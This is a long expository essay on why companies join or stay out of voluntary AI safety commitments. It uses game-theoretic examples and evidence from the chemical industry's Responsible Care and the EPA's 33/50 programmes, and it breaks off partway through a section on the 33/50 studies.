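# Holdouts and free riders in voluntary AI safety commitments

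## Who joins a voluntary commitment, who stays out, and who gains

On September 29, 2026, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended a White House lunch at which AI companies agreed on a one-page safety accord with President Donald Trump. Neither company signed it, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to do something that no law requires, such as testing an AI model for dangerous abilities before release. AI companies have made a series of them since 2023, usually at a government's invitation. Other industries have made them for much longer, over toxic chemicals, nuclear plants and deforestation, and economists have studied the incentives since at least the 1990s. It is puzzling that any company joins, because each pays for its own precautions while much of the benefit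 (fewer accidents, a better name for the industry, no new law) goes to competitors that may have done nothing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats AI safety as a collective action problem of this kind. The paper uses "cooperating" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete over everything else, and frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, compete hard.

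### Signing and taking care are different things

A signatory is a company that has formally accepted a voluntary commitment. A holdout is a company that could join but does not, whatever its reasons. Microsoft and Amazon were holdouts from the September accord, and Meta is a holdout from the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which it refused to sign. These facts alone do not show how carefully the three companies build their systems.

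A free rider is a company that gains from others' precautions without doing its share. Many holdouts are free riders, but a company can stay out and still be careful. It might already have a strict safety framework (a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) and see nothing to gain from a weaker joint text. A non-complying member is also a free rider, because it takes credit for joining without doing what it promised.

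Research on industrial pollution and on AI races divides firms in much the same way. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, sorts firms into leaders, who join and cut pollution; laggards, who join but don't cut it; free riders, who stay out and don't cut it; and loners, who stay out but cut it anyway. Loners may be highly visible or foreign firms that already face strong outside pressure, and some may avoid a programme because its members have a bad reputation.

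*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers racing for a large prize. Each developer may first commit to safety, and then either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. A developer that commits and then skips precautions is punished with a loss of speed. Skipping them without a commitment counts as "honest" unsafe behaviour and goes unpunished. Han and colleagues defend this leniency by arguing that punishing every risk-taker does more harm than good when the risk is low and speed is valuable, and that a regulator may not know early in a technology's development whether that is the case. In their simulations, commitments backed by sanctions worked better than punishing all unsafe behaviour. That result depends on the sanctions, but the September accord has no penalties.

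The committed players in that game play safe if the other developer has also committed, and unsafe if it has not. This is a competitor-contingent commitment, which is a promise to take a precaution only if rivals take it too, or only while they do.

Coverage is the share of the risky activity that falls under a commitment. If nine of ten developers sign but the tenth trains half of the most capable models, coverage is 50 percent. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories to the September accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how much frontier training the accord covers.

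### What a company gets by joining

Outsiders often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so the firms in an industry share a reputation that any one of them can damage. Lenox describes this as a reputation commons. After an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies also fell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the same exposure in AI, where one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. Codes of conduct such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care are a way to protect this shared reputation, but a better reputation helps every firm in the industry, including those that never signed. The shared benefit therefore better explains why companies want a programme to exist than why any one of them would pay to join it.

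That requires a members-only benefit, such as a label, market access or lighter supervision, that outsiders cannot have. Lenox mentions evidence of due diligence in court, preference in government contracts and smaller fines. Such rewards attract the firms that value them most, which may be the firms with the most to hide (adverse selection). Once inside, a firm protected by membership has less reason to make an effort (moral hazard). Lenox favours expulsion as the remedy. In a comparison of four trade-association programmes, dirtier firms tended to join at least one of them and cleaner firms another, and Lenox suspects the difference was whether the association had ever expelled a member.

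A company may also join to prevent a law from being passed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this motive in three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the cuts and decide whether to bear the cost of organising a campaign for regulation. If they do, consumers and firms both lobby, and the lobbying determines how strict the law is. Finally, the firms produce and sell.

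Suppose, in a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 8 to the public and campaigning for it costs 5. Campaigning would therefore gain the public 3, so companies can prevent it with voluntary measures worth slightly more than 3, well short of the law's 8. If campaigning costs 9, nobody campaigns and the companies need do nothing. If it costs nothing, the companies would have to match the law in full, and they may prefer to risk legislation. In the full model, too, a credible threat of law produces voluntary effort over a middle range of organising costs. The effort grows as campaigning gets easier, but past a certain point it can collapse because the measures needed to prevent a campaign become too expensive.

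Under fairly mild conditions on how the lobbying works, the public is no worse off for having accepted the voluntary measures, since it could have campaigned and chose not to. This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that voluntary effort is binding, as when a firm installs cleaner production equipment that stays in place after politicians lose interest. A published AI policy is less binding because the company can quickly withdraw it.

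Maxwell and colleagues also looked at American data. Releases of seventeen then-unregulated toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used membership of two conservation groups per head of population to measure the threat of regulation, and found that states with higher membership had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. They controlled for income, population and geography, and allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. This is decent evidence for the theory, but states with more conservationists probably differ from other states in ways these controls miss.

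Free riding weakens this motive too, because companies that cannot coordinate would each rather let the others placate the public. In the model, some voluntary effort survives because a company will contribute when its own contribution decides whether the campaign happens.

### Ten firms and one precaution

Many voluntary agreements hold together because of that pivotal company. The idea comes from the theory of cartels. A cartel's members hold back output to keep the price up, while outsiders sell as much as they like at the same price, so an outsider always earns more than a member. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) pointed out that a member may still gain nothing by leaving, because when the number of firms is finite, its departure lowers the price.

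They gave two conditions for a group to last. It is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, once that firm takes into account how its departure would affect everyone else. It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. They proved that when firms are identical, some group always meets both conditions, though it may be small. In their worked example, the stable cartel has three members in any industry of four or more firms.

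The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose an industry has ten identical firms, and each can take a precaution that costs it 10 and is worth 3 to every firm, itself included. A firm acting alone would lose 7, so it does not act. A group of *k* firms can agree to take the precaution together, and its members act only if they gain as a group. If they act, each member nets 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gets 3*k*.

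| Firms taking the precaution | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | no outsiders | 200 |

Three firms would lose by acting, so a group of three does nothing and the outcome in the top row never occurs. Four is the smallest group that gains, and it is the stable one because no firm gains by leaving or joining. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they give up the precaution and the firm that left drops from 2 to 0. If a fifth firm joins, it nets 5, when it was getting 12 without taking the precaution.

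Any larger group is unstable, because a firm that leaves a group of five or more saves 10 and loses only the 3 that its own precaution brought it, while the others carry on without it. The industry ends up with 80 out of a possible 200, and the six firms that contributed nothing get 72 of the 80. Having no group at all is a worse outcome that is also stable, because a single firm cannot profitably start one.

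Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reached the same result for an industry under threat of a pollution tax. A regulator sets a target for total emissions and will tax every firm if the industry misses it. The only stable group is the smallest one whose members profit from meeting the target. In their example with two firms, each earns 64 under the tax and 96 if they share the clean-up equally. If one firm does all the cleaning, it earns 84 and the other earns 100. The first firm keeps cleaning because it would earn only 64 if it stopped and the tax came in.

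In that setting, the industry still hits its target despite free riding, but at a higher total cost because one firm makes all the cuts. The ten-firm game has no target and no regulator checking the total, so free riding reduces safety. Most AI commitments resemble the ten-firm game in this respect. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties between countries, which no outside authority can enforce, and was pessimistic about what they can achieve when many countries share the resource.

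A small change to the game can make an agreement much easier to block. Suppose precautions also drive away customers, so that each member loses 3 in business to each outsider. This is displacement, the movement of the restricted activity from members to non-members. A member now nets 3*k* − 10 − 3(10 − *k*), which comes to −4 with six members and 2 with seven. The smallest viable group rises from four to seven. An agreement that reaches seven members has better coverage, but four refusals are now enough to prevent it, down from seven. If each outsider took 18 from each member, even a group of nine would lose money, so a single refusal would be enough. A company in that position would be rash to make a promise that did not depend on what its competitors did.

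In the original game, a members-only benefit can get all ten firms to join. A firm that stays out saves 10 and loses 3, so a benefit above 7 makes joining worthwhile whatever the others do. A smaller benefit can reduce membership. If it is worth 5, just two firms joining together each come out ahead by 1, and the stable group shrinks from four to two.

All of this assumes that members keep their word. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, criticize earlier theory for skipping the "obvious point" that somebody has to enforce even a voluntary agreement. If monitoring costs each member 3, a group of four firms no longer breaks even, and the smallest viable group is five.

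Real firms also differ in size, and one that gains 12 from its own precaution would take it without any agreement. The stable group of four holds together only because each firm believes the other three would quit if it left. If the others would carry on, out of principle or because they had already spent the money, a firm that left would get 9 instead of 2. I don't expect chief executives to know which of these situations they are in.

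The game is also played only once, whereas AI developers watch each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment and would both stop earning profits after a disaster. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm can hold back out of self-interest, without an agreement or government intervention. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Restraint is harder if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can then build up a lead before its rival responds.

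### How much damage one holdout does

In the ten-firm game, each precaution does the same amount of good whatever the other firms do, which is roughly true of cuts to many kinds of pollution. If nine firms act and one does not, the industry still gets 180 of the possible 200, so a single holdout does limited damage.

Other risks depend on the least careful firm, and economists call these weakest-link cases. If ten developers have models that could help somebody build a weapon, that person needs only one with poor safeguards. In the game, suppose the precautions are worth 30 to every firm if all ten take them and nothing otherwise. If nine firms take them and one doesn't, the nine have spent 90 in total and no firm benefits. Coverage of 90 percent, which is a good result when risks add up, can therefore be close to worthless here.

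Cooperation is easier in one respect in the weakest-link case, since a firm that drops its precaution loses its own 30 along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with people playing for shared rewards. Free riding was lowest when the smallest contribution determined what everybody got, and highest when the largest one did. (A safety technique that one lab publishes and every rival can copy is close to the largest-contribution case.) But the incentive works only on firms that value the result more than the precaution costs them. If the precaution costs one of the ten firms 35, that firm will not take it to gain 30, and its refusal wipes out the gains of the other nine.

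Which description fits AI depends on the type of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a firm that is behind can race without adding to the danger until it catches up. A holdout therefore matters little while it is well short of the frontier, but can undo everyone else's caution once it is there.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while each adds to a shared risk of catastrophe. If one lab adopts the slower pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the risk reduction does not happen. A voluntary pledge on speed therefore achieves little unless it binds every lab. In the main scenario, a common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.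 Gan took the 75 percent as an input from a published scenario, so the size of the drop is illustrative. The finding about one lab slowing down alone does not require a starting risk that high, but it depends on how the prize affects rivals' behaviour.

### Whether joining changed anything

Suppose that before a programme starts, the firms that later join each emit 40 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and the firms that stay out each emit 100. Five years later the figures are 36 and 90. Both groups have cut their emissions by 10 percent, perhaps because better equipment came on the market. The trade association can truthfully announce that its members pollute 60 percent less than other firms, but the difference was also 60 percent before the programme started.

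The gap between the groups is a selection effect, meaning that members and non-members already differed before the programme. The programme effect is the change in a member's conduct that would not have happened without the programme, which is zero in this example. If members had gone down to 30 tonnes while the others went down to 90, membership could arguably be credited with 6 tonnes per firm, because a 10 percent cut would have taken members only to 36.

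Even that calculation assumes that members would otherwise have followed the same trend as non-members. The firms that sign may be the ones that were already planning to clean up. Displacement can increase non-members' pollution, which makes members look better by comparison, while a threat of law that prompts the whole industry to clean up can make a useful programme seem to have no effect. Selection can also make members look worse than non-members if the worst polluters join for the label, even if joining reduced their pollution somewhat.

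*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies that signed the 2023 commitments and found that the high scorers tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Signing early and belonging to the forum may have made those companies more careful, but it is at least as plausible that companies that were already careful signed first. The scores cannot show which explanation is right because they cover only conduct after signing.

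## Responsible Care: a chemical industry code without penalties

American manufacturers have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency every year since 1987. In 1989 the chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary code on safety and pollution. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members before and after the code began, which the White House scores do not allow.

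The idea for Responsible Care came from Canada. In the early 1980s Dow Canada polled people at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the rest of the industry, as Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) recount in *Responsible Care*. The Canadian trade association already had a one-page statement of principles, but several members balked at signing it, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, the association made signing a condition of membership.

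The American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, followed in October 1989. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Members of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

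The codes prescribed activities and left the results to each company. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress once a year, the chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

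The pressure on members grew somewhat during the 1990s. The association set a deadline of December 1999 for putting all the practices in place, began reporting slow companies to a committee of its board, and in 2000 decided to rank its members and show them the ranking (Nash 2002, *Industry Codes of Practice*). Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. Members could also volunteer for an inspection by industry peers and invited outsiders, and about half had done so by July 2000. The inspectors checked whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and could keep it private.

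### Dirtier firms belonged

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. This small minority of firms accounted for about 80 percent of production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The federal register covers chemicals as different as food colouring and chlorine gas, and big plants usually emit more than small ones, so the researchers adjusted for both toxicity and plant size. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, based on the spill size at which the law requires emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. Then, for each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much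 a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score is the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and a firm's score is the average for its plants, with bigger plants counting for more.

On this measure, dirtier firms were more likely to be members when the code began. Membership was also more likely among firms in dirtier branches of the industry, large firms, firms that mainly made chemicals, and firms whose names or brands business students recognised. The higher membership among large and well-known firms fits the idea of a shared reputation, since a well-known chemical company loses most when the public turns against the industry. The higher membership among dirtier firms looks more like adverse selection.

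There are other explanations. The association required every member to adopt the code, and most firms in the programme had joined the association before the code existed and did not leave. King and Lenox add that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, or produced more per employee, and either would make their plants look dirty for their size. They also found no rush of dirty firms into the programme or clean firms out of it after 1990, as the firms that joined and those that left were both much like existing members.

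Responsible Care attracted heavily polluting firms and expelled none of its members. This is consistent with Lenox's suspicion that expulsions keep the worst firms out, but one programme cannot show what expulsions would have done.

### Members did not improve faster

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. To find out whether membership had contributed, King and Lenox first compared members and non-members from 1990 to 1996, adjusting for size, visibility, branch of the industry and existing pollution, since dirtier firms can usually cut emissions more cheaply. Members' scores improved slightly more slowly than those of comparable non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8.

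Members might still have differed from non-members in ways the data did not record, such as the age of their equipment. The researchers therefore also used a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time and so removes the influence of its permanent features. The estimate stayed negative but was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is a weak test, because only the few firms that joined or left during those years provide evidence about the effect of membership.

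The three years of data from before the code allow a better comparison. The table shows how many percentage points the yearly rate of emission cuts rose after 1990 for members and non-members of the association.

| What King and Lenox compared | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms, each against its own record | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, each against its own record | 19.3 | 10.7 |

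Non-members' improvement sped up more than members' in every row, and none of the gaps looks like chance. Members' plants also improved faster than before, so the paper's conclusion that members were improving no faster than before fits the figures for firms much better than the figures for plants.

The outsiders' success is harder to explain. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and regulators may have turned their attention to the companies without the label. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution at firms that had not joined, and comparing the two groups makes the program look like a failure. Another possible cause is the federal register, which had only recently made each plant's emissions public. Outsiders may also have been catching up on cheap improvements that members had already made, although the fact that members started out dirtier counts against this.

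### Correcting for who joins

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also considered the fixed-effects test weak and objected that King and Lenox had filled gaps in their plant-size data with a production figure that companies report unreliably. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their working paper follows 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members look better in the raw figures. Their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 percent at other plants. But members' plants were far more polluting on average, and a few very dirty plants can skew such an average. In an ordinary regression that controls for each plant's size, location and past pollution, membership is instead associated with more than 20 percent higher pollution per employee.

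Neither figure separates the programme effect from the selection effect. To do so, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the firm's other plants as the source of an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no direct effect on the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now requires less extra work, so Dow is more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then enters the programme for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. If membership reduces pollution, plants that enter this way should become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme.

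For firms with a single plant, which had no other plants to look at, the researchers relied on how common membership was in the firm's branch of the industry, whether the firm had been a member the year before, and whether it had belonged to the association before the code existed.

After this correction, the increase fell from more than 20 percent to about 5 percent, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Most of the apparent harm was therefore a selection effect. Any benefit was probably small too, since even a 2 percent reduction is well below the roughly 6 percent by which plants in general were cutting their pollution intensity every year.

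The working paper's abstract reports an increase of 7 to 9 percent "in several specifications", which are versions of the analysis that estimate the effect separately for different periods. The estimated increase was 7 percent for 1990 to 1995 and 9 percent for both 1990 to 1992 and 1999 to 2001. Each of these estimates barely meets the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. The estimates for the other periods were smaller and did not meet it.

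The version published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent and pollution intensity by 15.1 percent relative to comparable plants. Plants in that sample cut their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so joining would have cancelled nearly four years of those cuts. The estimate tripled between the draft and the published version, so it must depend heavily on the sample and the statistical model. Both versions found that membership did not reduce pollution, which is a safer conclusion than any particular figure for the increase.

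The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another, but Dow's engineers could presumably take a technique from New Jersey to Louisiana. The researchers found no sign of this in their statistical tests, though such tests cannot prove that an instrument is sound. In the Dow example, sharing the technique would make Responsible Care look better than it was, because the Louisiana plant would get cleaner whether or not membership had any effect.

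### Accidents and learning

Responsible Care began after a disaster, so pollution may be the wrong measure of it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concede that plant managers may have put the safety codes first. They later studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and that result favours the code.

Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that members' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69 percent. Their instrument this time was the share of a firm's toxic emissions covered by strict air-pollution rules. A firm that has to cut those emissions anyway can join more cheaply, and the equipment that cuts them, such as incinerators for waste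 gases, should have little effect on explosions or falls.

They attribute the contrast between safety and pollution to differences in cost. Safety depends largely on whether senior managers pay attention to it, and Responsible Care made chief executives sign an annual report and face their peers at quarterly regional meetings. Fewer accidents also lower insurance and liability costs. Reducing pollution usually takes new equipment, and a company may gain little from releasing less of a chemical that no law restricts.

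This explanation is plausible, but the 69 percent estimate is probably too high. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant. It also implies that, without the code, members' plants would have been almost four times as dangerous as other plants, which is a large gap to attribute to unobserved differences. Matching members' plants with outside plants that had similar observed characteristics gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. Matching doesn't account for unobserved differences, so that figure could be too low.

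Defenders of the programme also argue that companies learn from one another at its workshops. If so, the dirtiest plants should benefit most, because they have the most to learn. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found some evidence of this, as membership had more favourable effects at plants that had polluted heavily the year before. But it produced a statistically significant reduction in pollution intensity at only about 1 percent of participating plants.

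Some firms may have learned in ways that the emissions register could not detect. Nash summarises interviews that researchers held in 1995 with 16 mid-sized firms. Some had done little more than write down their existing practices, while managers at others spoke of a "whole new way of thinking". All 16 had begun auditing the carriers that moved their chemicals, and nearly all had become more involved with their neighbours. These are the companies' own accounts, though a carrier audit is a fairly concrete claim. The change did not reach every employee. Moffet and colleagues report that in a survey by the association the same year, 35 percent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was.

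### Why members stayed

A code can benefit companies even if their plants stay the same. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King describes later research suggesting that Responsible Care raised chemical firms' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of chemical production. This supports the defenders' claim that the code improved firms' reputations, at least among investors. But in Canada, where the programme was older and stricter, a 1999 survey for the industry found that the public thought it did at best a fair job of minimising risks to health and the environment.

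Companies outside the programme may well have shared this gain. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) examines why some voluntary programmes last for decades even though such free riding can drive firms out until a programme collapses.

One reason is that a company could not drop the code without leaving its trade association, which also lobbied for its members and helped them with public relations. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that a typical plant had a 40 percent chance of being in the programme if its firm had belonged to the association before the code existed, and a 7 percent chance otherwise. Leaving might also have looked like an admission of poor conduct. A few companies had so much at stake that they probably gained from joining whatever the others did, like the firm in the ten-firm game that gains more from its own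 precaution than it spends. King and Lenox give Du Pont as an example.

Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also faced fewer planned inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. Planned inspections are a good test for favouritism because a plant's current performance does not trigger them. Members' overall chance of an inspection did not fall, since the agency also inspects for other reasons.

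Members-only benefits like this can hold a programme together. It is reasonable for the agency to reward membership if members really are safer, as the accident study suggests. But until 2005 the programme did not require outside checks on what members did, so a careless company could get the lighter supervision as easily as a careful one.

### What outside audits changed

By 2002 the association had its own reasons to reform the code. Quality Digest reported that 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but that regulation had since caught up and the share had fallen to 25 percent. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders gave the programme little credit. Academic criticism also had an effect. Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, told the Duke Chronicle that the programme was taking Lenox's research seriously,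 and pointed to a new management system and outside verification of a new security programme.

Members argued intensely over whether to let outsiders certify the whole programme, but the association went ahead. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the new rules in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited firms inspect the company's headquarters and plants. They check that the company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but they do not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

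The reform applied only to members, so researchers could compare their emissions with those of other chemical companies before and after it. If audits work, members' emissions should have started falling faster than other firms' after 2005. The published study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on average, even after correcting for self-selection.

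Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison across 1,136 plants and found no significant effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents. One speculative explanation is that Responsible Care had already made members safer through pressure among chief executives, which left less for audits to improve.

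There are two reasons not to dismiss audits altogether. The 2013 draft of the emissions study had shown some extra reduction at members' plants in 2009 and 2010, so audits may have taken time to work. The draft also excluded plants that moved into or out of the programme. If certification drove careless companies to resign, the membership would have improved without any plant changing its conduct, and a study of continuing members would miss that.

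King was more optimistic. In his article for the Tuck School of Business, he wrote that the reforms seemed to have had a positive effect and that members had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. He relied on research from 2005, when certification had only just begun, so it provides little evidence about the audits.

The Canadian industry association had required outside verification since 1994. Its members' emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. But Moffet and colleagues caution that reporting laws, legal limits on some chemicals and a separate government programme all contributed. Members also had more than 90 percent of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, so there were hardly any outsiders to compare them with. The association did ask one company to leave for neglecting its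 duties to consult the public.

American chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and sell to other businesses, went further. Nash reports that their association ended three companies' memberships in 1995 for refusing to submit their environmental policies for outside review. It ended nine more after it began requiring on-site audits in 1998. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept these requirements, because Responsible Care obliged manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and a distributor that failed the check could lose its supplier. A single audit that satisfied every manufacturer was also less trouble than a separate one for each. When Nash wrote in 2002, researchers had not yet measured whether the stricter code had made the distributors safer.

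## The 33/50 and Climate Challenge programmes: early joiners and late joiners

Responsible Care never gave its members a numerical target. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began the voluntary 33/50 programme, named after its two targets. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, toluene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. The targets applied to the country as a whole. Each company chose its own goal and could abandon it without penalty.

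In return, the EPA offered mainly publicity. It named members in its reports, gave them certificates and ran workshops on preventing pollution. Releases of the 17 chemicals had halved by 1994, a year early. In its final report on the programme, the EPA gave most of the credit to the companies that took part (EPA, 1999).

### Who signed

In March 1991, the EPA invited the roughly 500 companies with the largest releases to join. It invited about 4,500 others that July and another 2,500 over the next three years. About 17 percent of the invited companies joined, 1,294 in all, but they were responsible for 62 percent of the 1988 releases.

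Large polluters were the most likely to join 33/50. Of the companies invited first, 64 percent joined, and these accounted for 81 percent of that group's releases. Fewer than 14 percent of the companies invited later joined. Arora and Cason (1995), in *An Experiment in Voluntary Environmental Regulation*, found that the typical member was a large firm with substantial releases in an industry with many competitors. Their later paper, *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (1996), adds that customer pressure also mattered.

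Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains the pattern. A company with large releases can win goodwill by making large cuts, and it is also easy to single out. Soon after the federal register of toxic releases first appeared, citizen groups bought a full page in the New York Times to name the ten biggest polluters of land, water and air, and firms that featured prominently went straight to the EPA with pledges. Industries that advertised heavily, and so depended on the public's opinion of them, joined more often. Cost discouraged some firms from joining, because those with high releases for each dollar of sales would have had to spend a large part of their revenue on cleaning up.

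EPA staff consulted extensively with the first group and had little contact with the rest, so some of the apparent effect of size may be due to persistent recruiting.

### Cuts made before the first invitation

The programme measured progress from 1988 but invited nobody until 1991, so companies could claim credit for cuts they had already made, and many did. Companies whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988 promised to cut a total of 370 million pounds. By 1990 they had already cut 164 million pounds, 44 percent of that total.

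Members cut their releases by 64 percent between 1988 and 1995, and non-members by 40 percent. That looks like a clear success for the programme until the period is split at 1990. The EPA's totals imply these average yearly cuts:

| | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995, during it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.8% | 14.6% | +3.8 |
| Non-members | 3.6% | 8.5% | +4.9 |

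Members were already cutting emissions three times as fast as other companies before the programme existed. Both groups sped up afterwards, and non-members sped up slightly more. On this simple comparison, the gap between the groups is a selection effect, and there is no sign that membership led to faster cuts.

Two years is a short baseline, though, and the programme may have helped companies that never joined. Arora and Cason argue that it did, because cleaner substitutes for the 17 chemicals became available to everybody. They also compared the 17 with the other chemicals on the register. In their early figures, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 16 percent between 1988 and 1990, while releases of the others fell by 24 percent. In the following year, the declines were 21 percent and 8 percent respectively. They conclude from this that members were not simply taking credit for earlier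 cuts.

The averages also hide many broken promises. Of the 779 companies with measurable pledges, 593 met or exceeded them and together cut their releases by 73 percent. The other 186 promised to cut releases by 54 million pounds but cut them by only 14 million, all of it before the programme started. Their releases rose slightly between 1990 and 1995. These non-complying members had the same public standing as other members unless somebody checked the register. Another 515 members made no promise that the EPA could measure against the 1988 baseline.

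### Chemicals that were already being phased out

Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer. Under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, the United States banned their production from January 1996. Companies had to stop relying on them whether or not they had joined the 33/50 programme.

These two chemicals accounted for 27 percent of the total reduction between 1990 and 1995. Without them, the reduction over those years is 40 percent instead of 47. The EPA still met its 50 percent target for the remaining fifteen chemicals, but only just in 1995, so the ban probably explains why the programme could finish a year early.

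A 40 percent fall is still well above the 25 percent fall in the register's other chemicals, and this difference is the best evidence in the totals that the programme had an effect. But the other fifteen chemicals were also coming under regulation. Bi and Khanna (2008) point out in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* that Congress had classed the programme's chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, and that companies expected strict technology standards for them around the end of the decade. A firm that expected to install new equipment anyway had reason to do it early and receive a certificate.

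Some of the reduction may also have come from plants sending more chemicals away for recycling, which the programme did not count. A company could therefore meet its pledge without reducing its use of the chemicals.

### Why the studies disagree

The first careful study, Khanna and Damon's *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), corrected for the kinds of chemical firm that joined and found that membership significantly reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Membership also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability, which suggests that members were spending real money and that investors approved.

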